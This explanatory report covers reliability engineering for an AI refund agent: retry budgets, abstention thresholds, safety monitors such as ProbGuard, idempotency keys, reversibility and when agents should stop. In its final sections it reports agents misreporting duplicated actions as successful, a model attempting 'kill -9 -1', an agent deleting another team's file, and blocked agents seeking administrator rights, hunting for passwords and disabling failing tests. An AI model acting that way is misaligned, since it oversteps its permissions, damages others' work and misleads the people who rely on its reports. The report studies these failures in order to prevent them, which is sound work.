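| The reply breaks off inside a tool request | Asks again with more room, at most three times |
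| Failures have continued for ten minutes, or an hour if nobody is watching | Stops and tells the user that their work is saved |

The list has no entry for "anything else". The time limit comes closest, since it ends a series of failures whatever their cause. Some retries, stalled replies and refusals are handled outside the central function, in other parts of the program where Joshi found several of the faults.

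Joshi then scored Crewroom against the paper's own checklist of 30 items. Eleven items held, 14 failed, and the tests did not cover the other five. A single counterexample was enough to fail an item, and the 14 failures came from 12 distinct observations. Nobody else checked the scores, most scenarios ran only once, and the tests used a script in place of the model, so the result is little evidence about harnesses in general. But the individual faults are credible, because Joshi built Crewroom and had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

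Some of the faults were false labels. Crewroom reported a refusal as an empty reply and asked the model again. It reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command kept running and finished. When Joshi pressed the keys to stop a 30-second command, Crewroom recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but it completed in all three trials. A mapping that assigns exactly one outcome to every case can still mislead people if it records what the harness requested instead of what happened. The shop should record a run as stopped only after confirming that its tools have stopped.

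### Retry budgets

The refund agent's rules allow the harness to retry after some failures. Retries multiply when several layers of a program make them independently. In Crewroom, the code that sends requests makes up to three attempts per round, and the loop that runs the turn allows up to six rounds, with waits in between. When Joshi placed a relay in front of the model to answer every request with an overload error, Crewroom sent 3 × 6 = 18 requests in about 260 seconds before giving up.

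The user could not see this. The chat counter never went above "2 of 10" because it restarted in each round, and the log showed three attempts. The screen also showed that Crewroom would stop trying about five minutes later than it did, because the process reached its limit on rounds before its time limit.

Another layer of retries would multiply the total again. If the shop's website submitted each failing conversation up to four times in total, one customer message could cause 4 × 18 = 72 requests.

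The cost depends on how often requests fail. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, and the harness makes at most n attempts, the average number of requests is

1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

With n = 18, the average is 1.01 attempts when 1% of attempts fail, 2 when half fail, 8.5 when 90% fail, and 18 when all fail. Retries add little traffic when failures are rare, but they add the most when the provider is least able to handle it. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* also warns that retries can turn a low error rate into higher traffic and lead to cascading failures.

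The remedy is for all layers to share a single budget for each series of failures, such as four attempts and 60 seconds. The series ends when either limit is reached. Joshi adds that no layer should retry a failure that another layer has already retried. Developers often have to turn off the automatic retries in the provider's software library, which are easy to forget. Some failures should not use the budget. Retrying will not fix a wrong password, and the harness should never simply repeat a payment that timed out.

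The budget also helps ensure that runs end. A total function always returns something, but it could return "try again" forever. With a limit of four attempts, it can return "try again" at most three times in a series. Joshi treats a series as over when an answer arrives, so a provider that alternates between failing and answering would keep renewing the budget. The step limit ends such a run, provided that every retry and tool call counts towards it. Joshi warns that a code path that skips the step counter can keep a turn going indefinitely.

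### Constrained decoding

Developers can also prevent some failures from reaching the mapping. Tool requests usually arrive as JSON, a text format made of named fields, and a schema states which fields a request must have and what type of value each may hold. Constrained decoding forces the model's output to fit the schema. As *ExtractBench* (2026) explains, the provider turns the schema into a grammar that determines which tokens may come next at each step. The software then picks only from those tokens.

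Suppose the model has written `"amount":` and the schema requires a whole number. The model gives a score of 4 to "£", 3 to "4" and 1 to "1". Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%, so the model would probably write a pound sign and the request would not parse. Constrained decoding removes "£" and applies softmax to the other two tokens, which raises the probability of "4" to 88% and that of "1" to 12%. The output will now parse, but constrained decoding does not check the amount against the order. If the correct refund is £40, the chance of starting with the wrong digit has risen from about 4% to 12%.

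Experiments also show that constraining output to a schema can correct its form without correcting its content. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested five small models whose output fitted the schema between 78.6% and 92.9% of the time. Constrained decoding raised this to 100% for all five. It fixed missing fields and values of the wrong type, but not errors of meaning, such as omitting a tool call the task needed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Llama and Mistral models that already produced valid tool calls every time. Adding a schema changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points.

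A schema can even make the content worse. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that a small model may need to write out its intermediate steps, and a rigid format leaves no room for them. The result can be a "wrong answer, valid schema". *ExtractBench* found that accuracy can fall when models extract data from documents under a schema. Without the constraint, a model that struggles with one part of a large form can skip a field or leave it empty, and the rest of its output stays usable.

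For the same reason, the shop's schema should let the model decline to give a value. If "amount" must be a number, a model that can't find the price still has to write one. The harness would have rejected a malformed reply, but instead it receives a plausible request for the wrong sum. If the schema also allows "unknown", the model can write that. No payment check will then pass, so the default sends the case to staff.

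The rule for malformed replies also has to stay in the table. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises replies that fit the schema, with two exceptions. A refusal takes priority over the schema, and a reply that reaches its length limit may end before the format is complete. Providers also support only some features of the schema language, and very large schemas can fail. In *ExtractBench*'s tests, a 369-field schema for company filings produced no valid output.

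A correctly formatted value can pass every rule in the table and still be false. Suppose a customer returns a £15 shirt from a £60 order and the model requests a refund of £51. The amount is a whole number in the right field and is less than the customer paid, so a harness that checks only the schema and the order total will send the money.

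## How can a system detect failures that raise no error?

The £51 refund for a £15 shirt goes through because nothing in the harness compares the request with the returned item. A harness can route a failure to a safe outcome only if some signal distinguishes the failure from a success. The agent's judgement is a weak signal, since agents often accept plausible but wrong values from their tools.

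### Checks against independent facts

The cheapest signals come from comparing the model's output with facts that the model did not supply. Before the refund agent pays, ordinary code can check that:

- the amount is no more than the customer paid for the returned items, minus any earlier refunds on them
- the order belongs to the customer who is logged in
- the warehouse has scanned the items back in
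- the tool returned as many refund records as the database holds for that order.

The first check stops the £51 payment. Code can also check some of what the agent tells customers. If a message says "I have refunded £40", the harness can look for a £40 payment in the provider's records before sending the message.

The facts used to check a model's output have to be independent of the model. Suppose an agent issuing a refund mixes up two orders from the same customer, and the harness looks up the price using the order number in the agent's request. The refund amount will match the price because both belong to the wrong order. The harness should take the order number from the label on the returned parcel.

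These checks take milliseconds and rarely raise false alarms, but they only work where the shop has a fact to compare with the reply. If the returns policy does not mention gift cards, the shop has no record against which to check an agent's claim that it never refunds them. At best, it can estimate how likely such a reply is to be wrong and decide whether to send it.

### Chow's rule

Selective prediction means answering only when an answer is likely enough to be right. The threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, an abstention costs 1 and a correct answer costs nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being wrong, answering costs 10p on average and abstaining always costs 1. Abstaining is cheaper when

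10p > 1, or p > 0.1

In general, a system should abstain when p, the probability that its answer is wrong, is greater than the loss from an abstention divided by the loss from a wrong answer. C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970. It minimises the total expected loss, which is a sum over separate cases, by choosing the option with the lower expected loss in each case.

The costs can change during the day. If the shop's staff are so busy that an abstention costs 3, the agent should answer unless the chance of error exceeds 0.3.

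The rule also depends on p being accurate. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If a model reports a 5% chance of error but is wrong 30% of the time, the rule will send out answers with an average loss of 3, when abstaining would have given a loss of 1.

### Risk and coverage

For a system that sometimes abstains, coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The table shows an invented set of 1,000 customer questions, with penalties of 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for an abstention.

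| The agent abstains if its estimated chance of error is | Answers | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 1,000 | 105 | 100% | 10.5% | 1,050 |
| Above 30% | 900 | 55 | 90% | 6.1% | 650 |
| Above 10% | 700 | 15 | 70% | 2.1% | 450 |
| Above 2% | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% | 550 |

The total penalty for wrong answers and abstentions is lowest at Chow's threshold of 10%. A stricter threshold prevents ten more wrong answers but adds 200 abstentions, most of them on questions the agent would have answered correctly.

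Abstaining lowers the risk only if the agent's estimates rank the questions roughly by how likely it is to answer them correctly. If the estimates were unrelated to correctness, the risk would stay near 10.5% at any coverage, because the discarded answers would be wrong about as often as the ones kept.

### Conformal risk control

A threshold that worked on 1,000 past questions may have worked partly by luck. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold with a guarantee about the next case. The shop first picks a limit, such as wrong answers to at most 2% of all questions, with abstentions counted as harmless. It then takes n past questions with known correct answers and counts the wrong answers, k, that each threshold would have let through. A threshold qualifies if

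(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.02

The shop uses the loosest threshold that qualifies. The added 1 in the numerator counts the next question as a wrong answer, which allows for bad luck in the sample. With 1,000 past questions, k can be at most 19. In the table above, the 10% threshold qualifies with 15 wrong answers, and the 30% threshold fails with 55. With fewer than 49 past questions, no threshold qualifies even if the agent got every answer right, so it would have to abstain every time.

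The method guarantees that the probability of a wrong answer to the next question is at most 2%. This holds for any model the shop uses, even one with badly calibrated confidence, although poor confidence scores lead to more abstentions. But the guarantee requires the past questions and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new returns policy, a new model version or an attacker who adapts to the agent breaks this assumption.

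The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate. If 1% of questions concern gift cards and the agent gets every one wrong, the overall error rate can still be below 2%.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The shop could try to detect when new messages no longer resemble old ones. A common method turns each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software measures the distance between a new message's embedding and the nearest old ones, and raises an alarm if it is too great. The developers might set the limit so that 5% of familiar messages exceed it. They can also train the detector on examples of unusual messages, but it may then miss unusual messages of other kinds.

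No detector can reliably separate messages that overlap. Consider every possible set of messages, and compare the share of unfamiliar messages that falls into the set with the share of familiar messages that does. The largest difference for any set is the total variation distance, D. Since the messages that trigger an alarm are one such set,

share of unfamiliar messages caught ≤ false-alarm rate + D

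Requests about gift cards read much like other refund requests. If the total variation distance D between the two kinds of request is 0.1, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most 15% of the gift card requests. The shop can't calculate D in advance because it has no sample of the messages it didn't expect. Any detector that lets familiar messages through will also let through unfamiliar ones that look the same to it, so no detector works against every kind of unfamiliar input.

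A weak detector can still reveal a change across many messages. With 10,000 familiar messages a week and a 5% false-alarm rate, the shop should see about 500 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 22. If it sees 600, something has almost certainly changed, though nobody can tell which of the 600 flagged messages are responsible.

An unfamiliar input also does not always lead to a wrong answer, and a model can give a false answer to a question it has seen thousands of times.

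### Confidence and agreement in language models

A language model can estimate its own chance of error in several ways. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is, but the stated figure tends to be too high. For another estimate, called P(True), the software asks the model in a fresh chat whether its answer is correct, then uses the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible replies instead of the reply it writes. Developers have to calibrate this number on questions with known answers before they can treat it as a probability of being right.

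Developers might prefer to state the threshold in the prompt and let the model apply it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of four small open models. The prompt set a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. Setting t to 0.9 is equivalent to Chow's rule with penalties of 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for abstaining.

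The models hardly responded to the threshold, t. With t at 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction included, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The models did little better when Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was right, so that they only had to compare it with t. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

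Larger models may do better. Moon reports that in an earlier test by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the confidence threshold t rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored below a model that always abstains. A harness can instead apply the threshold in code, so that raising it never increases the share of questions answered. This still depends on well-calibrated confidence scores. When Moon calibrated confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the calibration to another, the threshold in code did worse at 0.75 than the simple "I abstain" line.

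The harness can also check whether the model's answers agree with each other. It asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and groups the replies by meaning. If six replies give a return period of 30 days, three give 14 and one gives 60, the model is probably guessing. This check takes ten times as much compute, and it fails when the model is consistently wrong. For example, a model that learned an old returns policy may give the outdated answer "30 days" every time.

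Different models can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models excerpts from US court opinions and asked them to pick the holding (a court's ruling on a point of law) for which the opinion cited an earlier case. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right choice was "none". Each of the six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these items, and in one of them all six picked the same wrong holding. Most of these models were inexpensive, and all ran at low reasoning settings.

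Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a holding in 30% of the items that had no correct one, against 38% for the best text-generating model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Jev also abstained on 26% of the items that did have a correct holding, against fewer than 8% for Gemini. In total, Jev made about 129 fewer wrong picks on the first group and more than 660 more needless abstentions on the second. On this comparison, Jev is the better choice only if a wrong pick does more than about five times as much harm as a needless abstention. It was more useful to combine the two kinds of model. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model chose the same option, and sending the remaining items to a person, halved Gemini's wrong citations.

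### Training models to abstain

Models guess partly because of how developers train and score them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that the usual statistical objective produces a model that makes errors even if its training data contains none. Scoring then rewards guesses. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), four of the most widely used benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, give no credit for declining to answer. On a question with four options, a random guess scores 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero.

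*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 20 models abstain on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. Some questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others lack a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about a 5mg/kg dose. The models recognised famous unanswered questions almost perfectly but rarely abstained on medical questions with missing information. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

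*AbstentionBench* found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on math and science problems from which the researchers had removed essential facts. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal signals that a problem is unsolvable but do not report this in their answers. The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures do not describe today's best models. The model used to judge the replies also agreed with human labels only 88% of the time.

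Developers can train models directly to abstain from answering. *EARS* (2026) describes two such efforts. Abstain-R1 uses reinforcement learning (training with rewards) to teach models to decline vague requests and ask a useful follow-up question. LatentRefusal detects unanswerable database requests from the model's internal activity, so it doesn't rely on the model to state that it can't answer.

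Trained abstention can be fragile. Moon trained the open model OLMo 3 7B to abstain at two stated thresholds. The model did not follow other thresholds consistently, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. When trained at four thresholds, it answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test Moon had set in advance. A business that relies on trained abstention should therefore measure it again after every change to the prompt.

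### How often leading models guess

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests how often models guess when they do not know a fact. Its measure, the "hallucination rate", has a precise definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that half of all its answers were wrong. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0%, the best possible score.

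The rates range from 4% to 59% across models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort. The effort setting also matters, since Carbon's rate falls to 4% at medium effort.

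A model with a high rate can still be the better choice. The table combines the published rates with each model's accuracy. The number of wrong answers for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The last column applies the penalties from Chow's rule and counts partial answers as abstentions.

| Model | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Cost at 10 per wrong answer and 1 per abstention |
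|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 71 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 129 |

Fable 5.2 can answer far more questions correctly, but it guesses on about 57% of the ones it can't. If a wrong answer is penalized ten times as heavily as an abstention, Argon has the lowest total penalty of the three models, even though it can answer the fewest questions correctly. If a wrong answer is penalized only three times as heavily, the order reverses, and Fable 5.2 has the lowest penalty at 45, compared with 51 for Carbon and 56 for Argon.

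The test supplies no documents or search tools (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025), so these figures measure what models remember. A refund agent that looks up every order should guess less often. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the test in October, it removed questions that had become too easy, so rates from earlier versions are not comparable.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the agent sends 10,000 replies, of which 100 are wrong. A detector catches 90% of the wrong replies and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct ones:

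| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct replies | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real. Employees who find nothing wrong in most of the flagged cases they check may start approving flagged cases without looking. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

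The detector can still be worth using. A reply that triggers an alarm has a 15% chance of being wrong, which is above Chow's threshold of 10%. Suppose each abstention carries a penalty of 1 and each wrong reply a penalty of 10. If the harness abstains on all 585 alarms and 10 wrong replies go undetected, the total penalty is 585 × 1 + 10 × 10 = 685, compared with 100 × 10 = 1,000 without the detector. If the penalty per wrong reply were 3, the detector would raise the total from 300 to 615. The detector lowers the total only when that penalty is above about 6.5.

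The shop can also run a second check on the 585 flagged replies. If this check is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it flags 81 wrong replies and about 25 correct ones. About 77% of the remaining alarms are then real, but the two checks together miss 19 wrong replies instead of 10. The same model given two different prompts is unlikely to make independent mistakes, so a check against the order database would be a better second stage.

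### Predicting an unsafe state with ProbGuard

The checks so far examine one reply or action at a time, but an agent can reach a dangerous state through steps that each look harmless. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates this danger in advance. In its example, a household robot turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. Neither step breaks a rule, but staying away for more than ten minutes does.

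An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe. The software then records past runs and counts how often the agent moved from each state to each of the others. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of that move is about 17%. The monitor uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and it intervenes if that chance falls below a chosen threshold.

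The shop could mark "paid the wrong amount" as unsafe for the refund agent. Suppose that in 200 past runs the agent discussed a sum with the customer before looking up the order. In 170 it then looked up the order and paid correctly. In the other 30 it requested the payment without looking up the order, and 15 of those payments were wrong. The chance of staying safe after such a discussion is therefore 185/200, or 92.5%. If the monitor required at least 95%, it would step in before the agent requested any money.

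Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in a driving simulator and on a simulated household agent. In the driving test, it gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. The longest reported warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.5, it raised false alarms in 75% of the safe scenarios. At 0.3, it raised none, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violations. In one of the two collision scenarios, the warning came only 0.34 seconds ahead, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly five metres in that time.

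The household agent, which used the older model GPT-4o-mini, shows what the interventions cost:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent if it is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs because it stopped nearly all work. At least 87% of runs ended safely but without completing the task. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt preserved most of the completed tasks, but the agent could ignore the warning, and one run in seven was still unsafe. Stopping a refund agent usually does little harm because an employee can finish the case, so the shop can set a stricter threshold than would be practical for a household robot.

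The monitor assumes that an agent's next step depends only on its current state. If the agent behaves differently after an angry message, and no yes-or-no fact records the anger, the estimate will be wrong. Wang and colleagues used only 30 past runs per scenario, but a formal guarantee on the estimates would require between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the type of system and guarantee.

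### Can anyone tell whether a guardrail is well placed?

People often call checks of this kind guardrails. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) examines whether that picture is too simple and turns to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. One objection to the picture is that an engineer can see where a mountain road needs a barrier, but the developers of a large model don't know which inputs lead to harmful outputs, so they can't tell whether a filter covers all the dangerous ones.

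This is largely right for filters that judge text. The limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs also support it, because developers can test a filter only on inputs they have thought of or collected. They can still estimate how often it fails. If reviewers read 300 random replies that passed the filter and find none harmful, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such replies are harmful. But this estimate covers only ordinary traffic, and an attacker will look for what the filter misses.

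The objection is much weaker for checks on actions. The refund agent can produce endless variations of text, but it can move money only through one payment tool, and every request to that tool includes an order and an amount. A rule that no refund may exceed the price paid works for every input, including those nobody foresaw, as long as the order data is correct and the agent has no other way to move money. Engineers can inspect that boundary because they built it. The shop should put its strictest checks at the payment tool and use filters on the agent's messages to reduce errors, since those filters will never catch them all.

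## When should an agent stop, undo or ask for help?

The payment tool also makes stopping difficult. A model that only answers questions is easy to stop because the harness can discard the text and nothing else has changed, but an agent may already have acted. If the harness stops the refund agent halfway through a case, the shop may have sent the money without telling the customer, or told the customer about a refund it hasn't sent. Stopping the agent doesn't undo its earlier actions. Somebody has to find out what they were before deciding whether to finish the job, reverse it or hand it over, and sometimes nobody can find out straight away.

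### A refund that times out

Suppose the harness asks the payment provider at 14:00:00 to refund £40 and gives up waiting at 14:00:30. It has no way to tell which of these happened:

- The request got lost on the way, and no money has moved.
- The provider sent the money, but its confirmation got lost.
- The request is in a queue at the provider, which will send the money at 14:02.

If the harness treats the timeout as a failure and pays again, the customer ends up with £80 in the last two cases. If it treats the timeout as a success and closes the case, the customer gets nothing in the first.

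The harness therefore needs a separate label, "outcome unknown", with its own rules. The shop already holds any case with an unconfirmed payment, but "held" also covers cases in which nothing has happened yet, such as a cancellation waiting for the morning shift. An employee who picks up a held case can't tell whether it is safe to pay. For a case labeled "outcome unknown", the harness sends no second request that the provider could mistake for a new payment, the shop tells the customer that it is confirming the refund, and a timer makes sure that somebody finds out whether the payment went through.

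The agent's own report can't replace this label. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) found that agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they carried out an action twice.

### Why checking before a retry can fail

To avoid a duplicate payment, an agent can check the provider's records before trying again. Li tested how well this works with nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar tasks. The test software injected faults such as timeouts, then graded each run against a ledger of what had taken effect.

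Checking before retrying works well when only the confirmation is missing. The six strongest models nearly always checked, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of these runs. When the first request was still in progress, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. In the refund example, the agent checks at 14:00:40, finds no payment and issues the refund again at 14:00:45. The original request then goes through at 14:02, so the refund is paid twice.

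All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them waited as long as new entries take to appear in the service's records, but they started counting at the error, before the original request had taken effect.

Li proves that no agent can solve this by checking alone, however capable it is. Suppose an agent always completes a lost refund within T seconds of the timeout. To do that, it must send a second request at some point within those T seconds. Now suppose that the first request was not lost, and that the provider will execute it δ seconds after the timeout, where

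δ > T + λ

and λ is the delay before a payment appears in the provider's records. Until the agent sends its second request, every check gives the same result as if the first request had been lost. The agent therefore sends the second request in this case too, and the customer gets paid twice.

The proof assumes that the agent doesn't know an upper limit on δ. If the provider guarantees that it never executes a request more than Δ seconds late, the agent can wait Δ + λ seconds and then trust what it finds, but few providers document such a limit. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds and the harness waited two minutes before checking, every action happened exactly once in 99% of runs. This happened in only 84% of runs when delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours and the harness waited an hour.

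Some duplicates occur without any error. When the simulated network delivered a successful request twice, the strongest models ended up with a duplicate in 74% of runs because nothing prompted them to check.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking a support ticket as closed is idempotent, but paying £40 is not. To make a payment safe to retry, the harness attaches an idempotency key to the request, which is a unique label such as "refund-7731". If the provider receives the same key again, it returns the original result and sends no more money.

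After a timeout, the harness can then repeat the request with the same key until it gets a confirmation. If the first request got lost, a repeat pays the customer. If it went through, or goes through later, only one of the requests takes effect. The customer receives £40 in either case, and the label changes from "outcome unknown" to "completed".

In Li's tests, offering a key on every action that needed one lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates all involved an agent that sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end. When Li added the silent retries that many software libraries perform by default, without keys, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

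Models can also be sensitive to how a prompt describes the keys. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave agents a valid key and an irrelevant extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger versions, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, reused the valid key every time. A shop shouldn't have to depend on the model choosing the right key, since ordinary code in the harness can attach the key and prevent the model from changing it.

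The code must still give every retry of a refund the same key and every new refund a different one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a time window. With one-hour windows, a first attempt at 14:59:50 and a retry at 15:00:20 would get different keys, and the provider could pay the customer twice. Two separate refunds with identical content in the same hour would share a key, and the provider would ignore the second. The shop could avoid both problems by using the number that the warehouse assigns when it scans a returned item, because each refund has its own number, which stays the same when the agent retries.

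If the provider doesn't accept keys or guarantee a time limit, the agent can only hold the case or ask someone with access to more information.

### Checkpoints and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved record from which a run can continue after a crash. The harness should save the refund amount and the key in a checkpoint before it sends the request, then record the confirmation when it arrives. If the program crashes between these two saves, it restarts with a refund that has a key but no confirmation. It then labels the refund "outcome unknown" and repeats the request with the same key. If the harness saved only confirmed payments, it would have no record of the attempt or its key after the crash.

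Returning an agent to an earlier checkpoint doesn't reverse a payment it has made since then. Its restored memory has no record of the payment, so it may pay again. Li mentions a system called AgentRewind that avoids this by treating calls to outside services as irreversible and replaying their recorded results when it rewinds an agent.

A compensating action is a new action that makes up for an earlier one. If a customer has received £80 instead of £40, the shop can ask for the extra £40 back, but the customer may refuse. Even a successful compensating action does not erase the mistake. A customer who was charged twice may have paid an overdraft fee before the refund arrived, and Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later.

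The harness should run a compensating action only after it has confirmed what the original action did. If it tries to recover a £40 refund that was never sent, it takes £40 from a customer who is already owed £40. The compensating action can also time out, so it needs its own key and checkpoint.

When a task has several steps, the agent should leave the step that is hardest to reverse until last. Suppose a customer exchanges a coat for a cheaper one. If the agent reserves the new coat first and then finds that it can't refund the difference, it can release the reservation. If it refunds the difference first and then finds that the new coat is sold out, it has to correct a payment it has already made.

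### How far can an action be reversed?

The refund agent's actions fall into five levels:

| Level | Example | What the harness requires |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Looking up an order | Only the usual limits on steps and retries |
| Fully reversible | Changing the status of a case | Save the old value first |
| Reversible for a while | Scheduling a payment for this evening | Run the slower checks before the payment goes out |
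| Can only be compensated | Sending £40 | A key, a checkpoint and every payment check |
| Irreversible | Sending one customer's address to another | An employee's approval, or no such tool at all |

How reversible an action is depends on the system as well as the action. If the harness holds every email for five minutes before sending it, an email can be cancelled during that time. Deleting an order record is reversible if the shop has a backup that the agent can't also delete.

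An agent that gets stuck may choose an action far more destructive than the problem requires. Schmalbach's *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung* discusses an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. An internal model found many stuck file searches on its machine, and every command it ran hung. It then tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, without letting any of them save their work first. Ending the stuck searches would have been enough. The command timed out and killed nothing, and OpenAI classified the incident as low severity, but if the command had worked, only the model's permissions would have limited the damage.

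In Gray Swan's test, the agent that deleted another team's file made a similar mistake, and that deletion took effect. A harness can guard against both mistakes by requiring the agent to list the exact items a destructive action will affect, and by rejecting any item that doesn't belong to the agent's task.

### The evidence that an agent is stuck

Keys and checkpoints help with a single uncertain action. An agent also has to recognise when nothing more it does can succeed, for example because the payment provider has closed the shop's account. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether coding agents recognise this and act on it.

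One study took 102 software repair tasks that an agent could normally solve and injected one of twelve blockers into each run. Six were barriers that only outside help could remove, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. Three prevented the agent from testing its repair but not from writing it. Two were temporary faults that cleared on a retry. The last was a report of a bug that did not exist. An agent that always gives up at the first error fails on the temporary faults, and one that never gives up fails on most of the other blockers.

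For each blocker except the temporary ones, the researchers wrote down what an agent had to observe to know its situation. For a protected folder, the agent had to have an edit refused and also either see that the folder belonged to the administrator or have its attempt to change the permissions refused. Code then found the step at which each run met this standard. Each run was limited to 80 steps, and the agent could end it honestly at any time by submitting its work as unverified.

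Eight models produced 19,371 runs. When the task needed outside help, the agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. Yet 33.5% of all these runs continued until the budget ran out. Agents made an average of 38.9 tool calls after they had enough evidence.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence to stop by step 5. It then retried the edit, tried to gain administrator rights, looked for protected passwords and disabled the failing test, stopping only when it ran out of steps. It made at least one unsafe request of this kind in 18.0% of its runs with persistent barriers, the highest rate of the eight models. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected in runs with persistent barriers came after the agent had enough evidence to stop, so stopping on time would have prevented all of them. This timing is less surprising given that most of the agents'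 activity came after that point.

The researchers then repeated the runs with a tool for asking a person for help and instructions on when to use it. Among pairs of runs in which the agent gathered enough evidence both with and without the tool, the share that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. (The first figure differs slightly from 33.5% because it leaves out runs without enough evidence.) Unsafe requests fell from 3.89% of runs to 0.68%. The experiment can't show how much the tool and the instructions each contributed, because the researchers added them together, as a business normally would.

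The tool also had drawbacks. In ten runs, the agent handed over a temporary fault without any repair, although the connection would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. The permanent version of this fault produced the same error message, so an agent could distinguish the two versions only by calling a third time.

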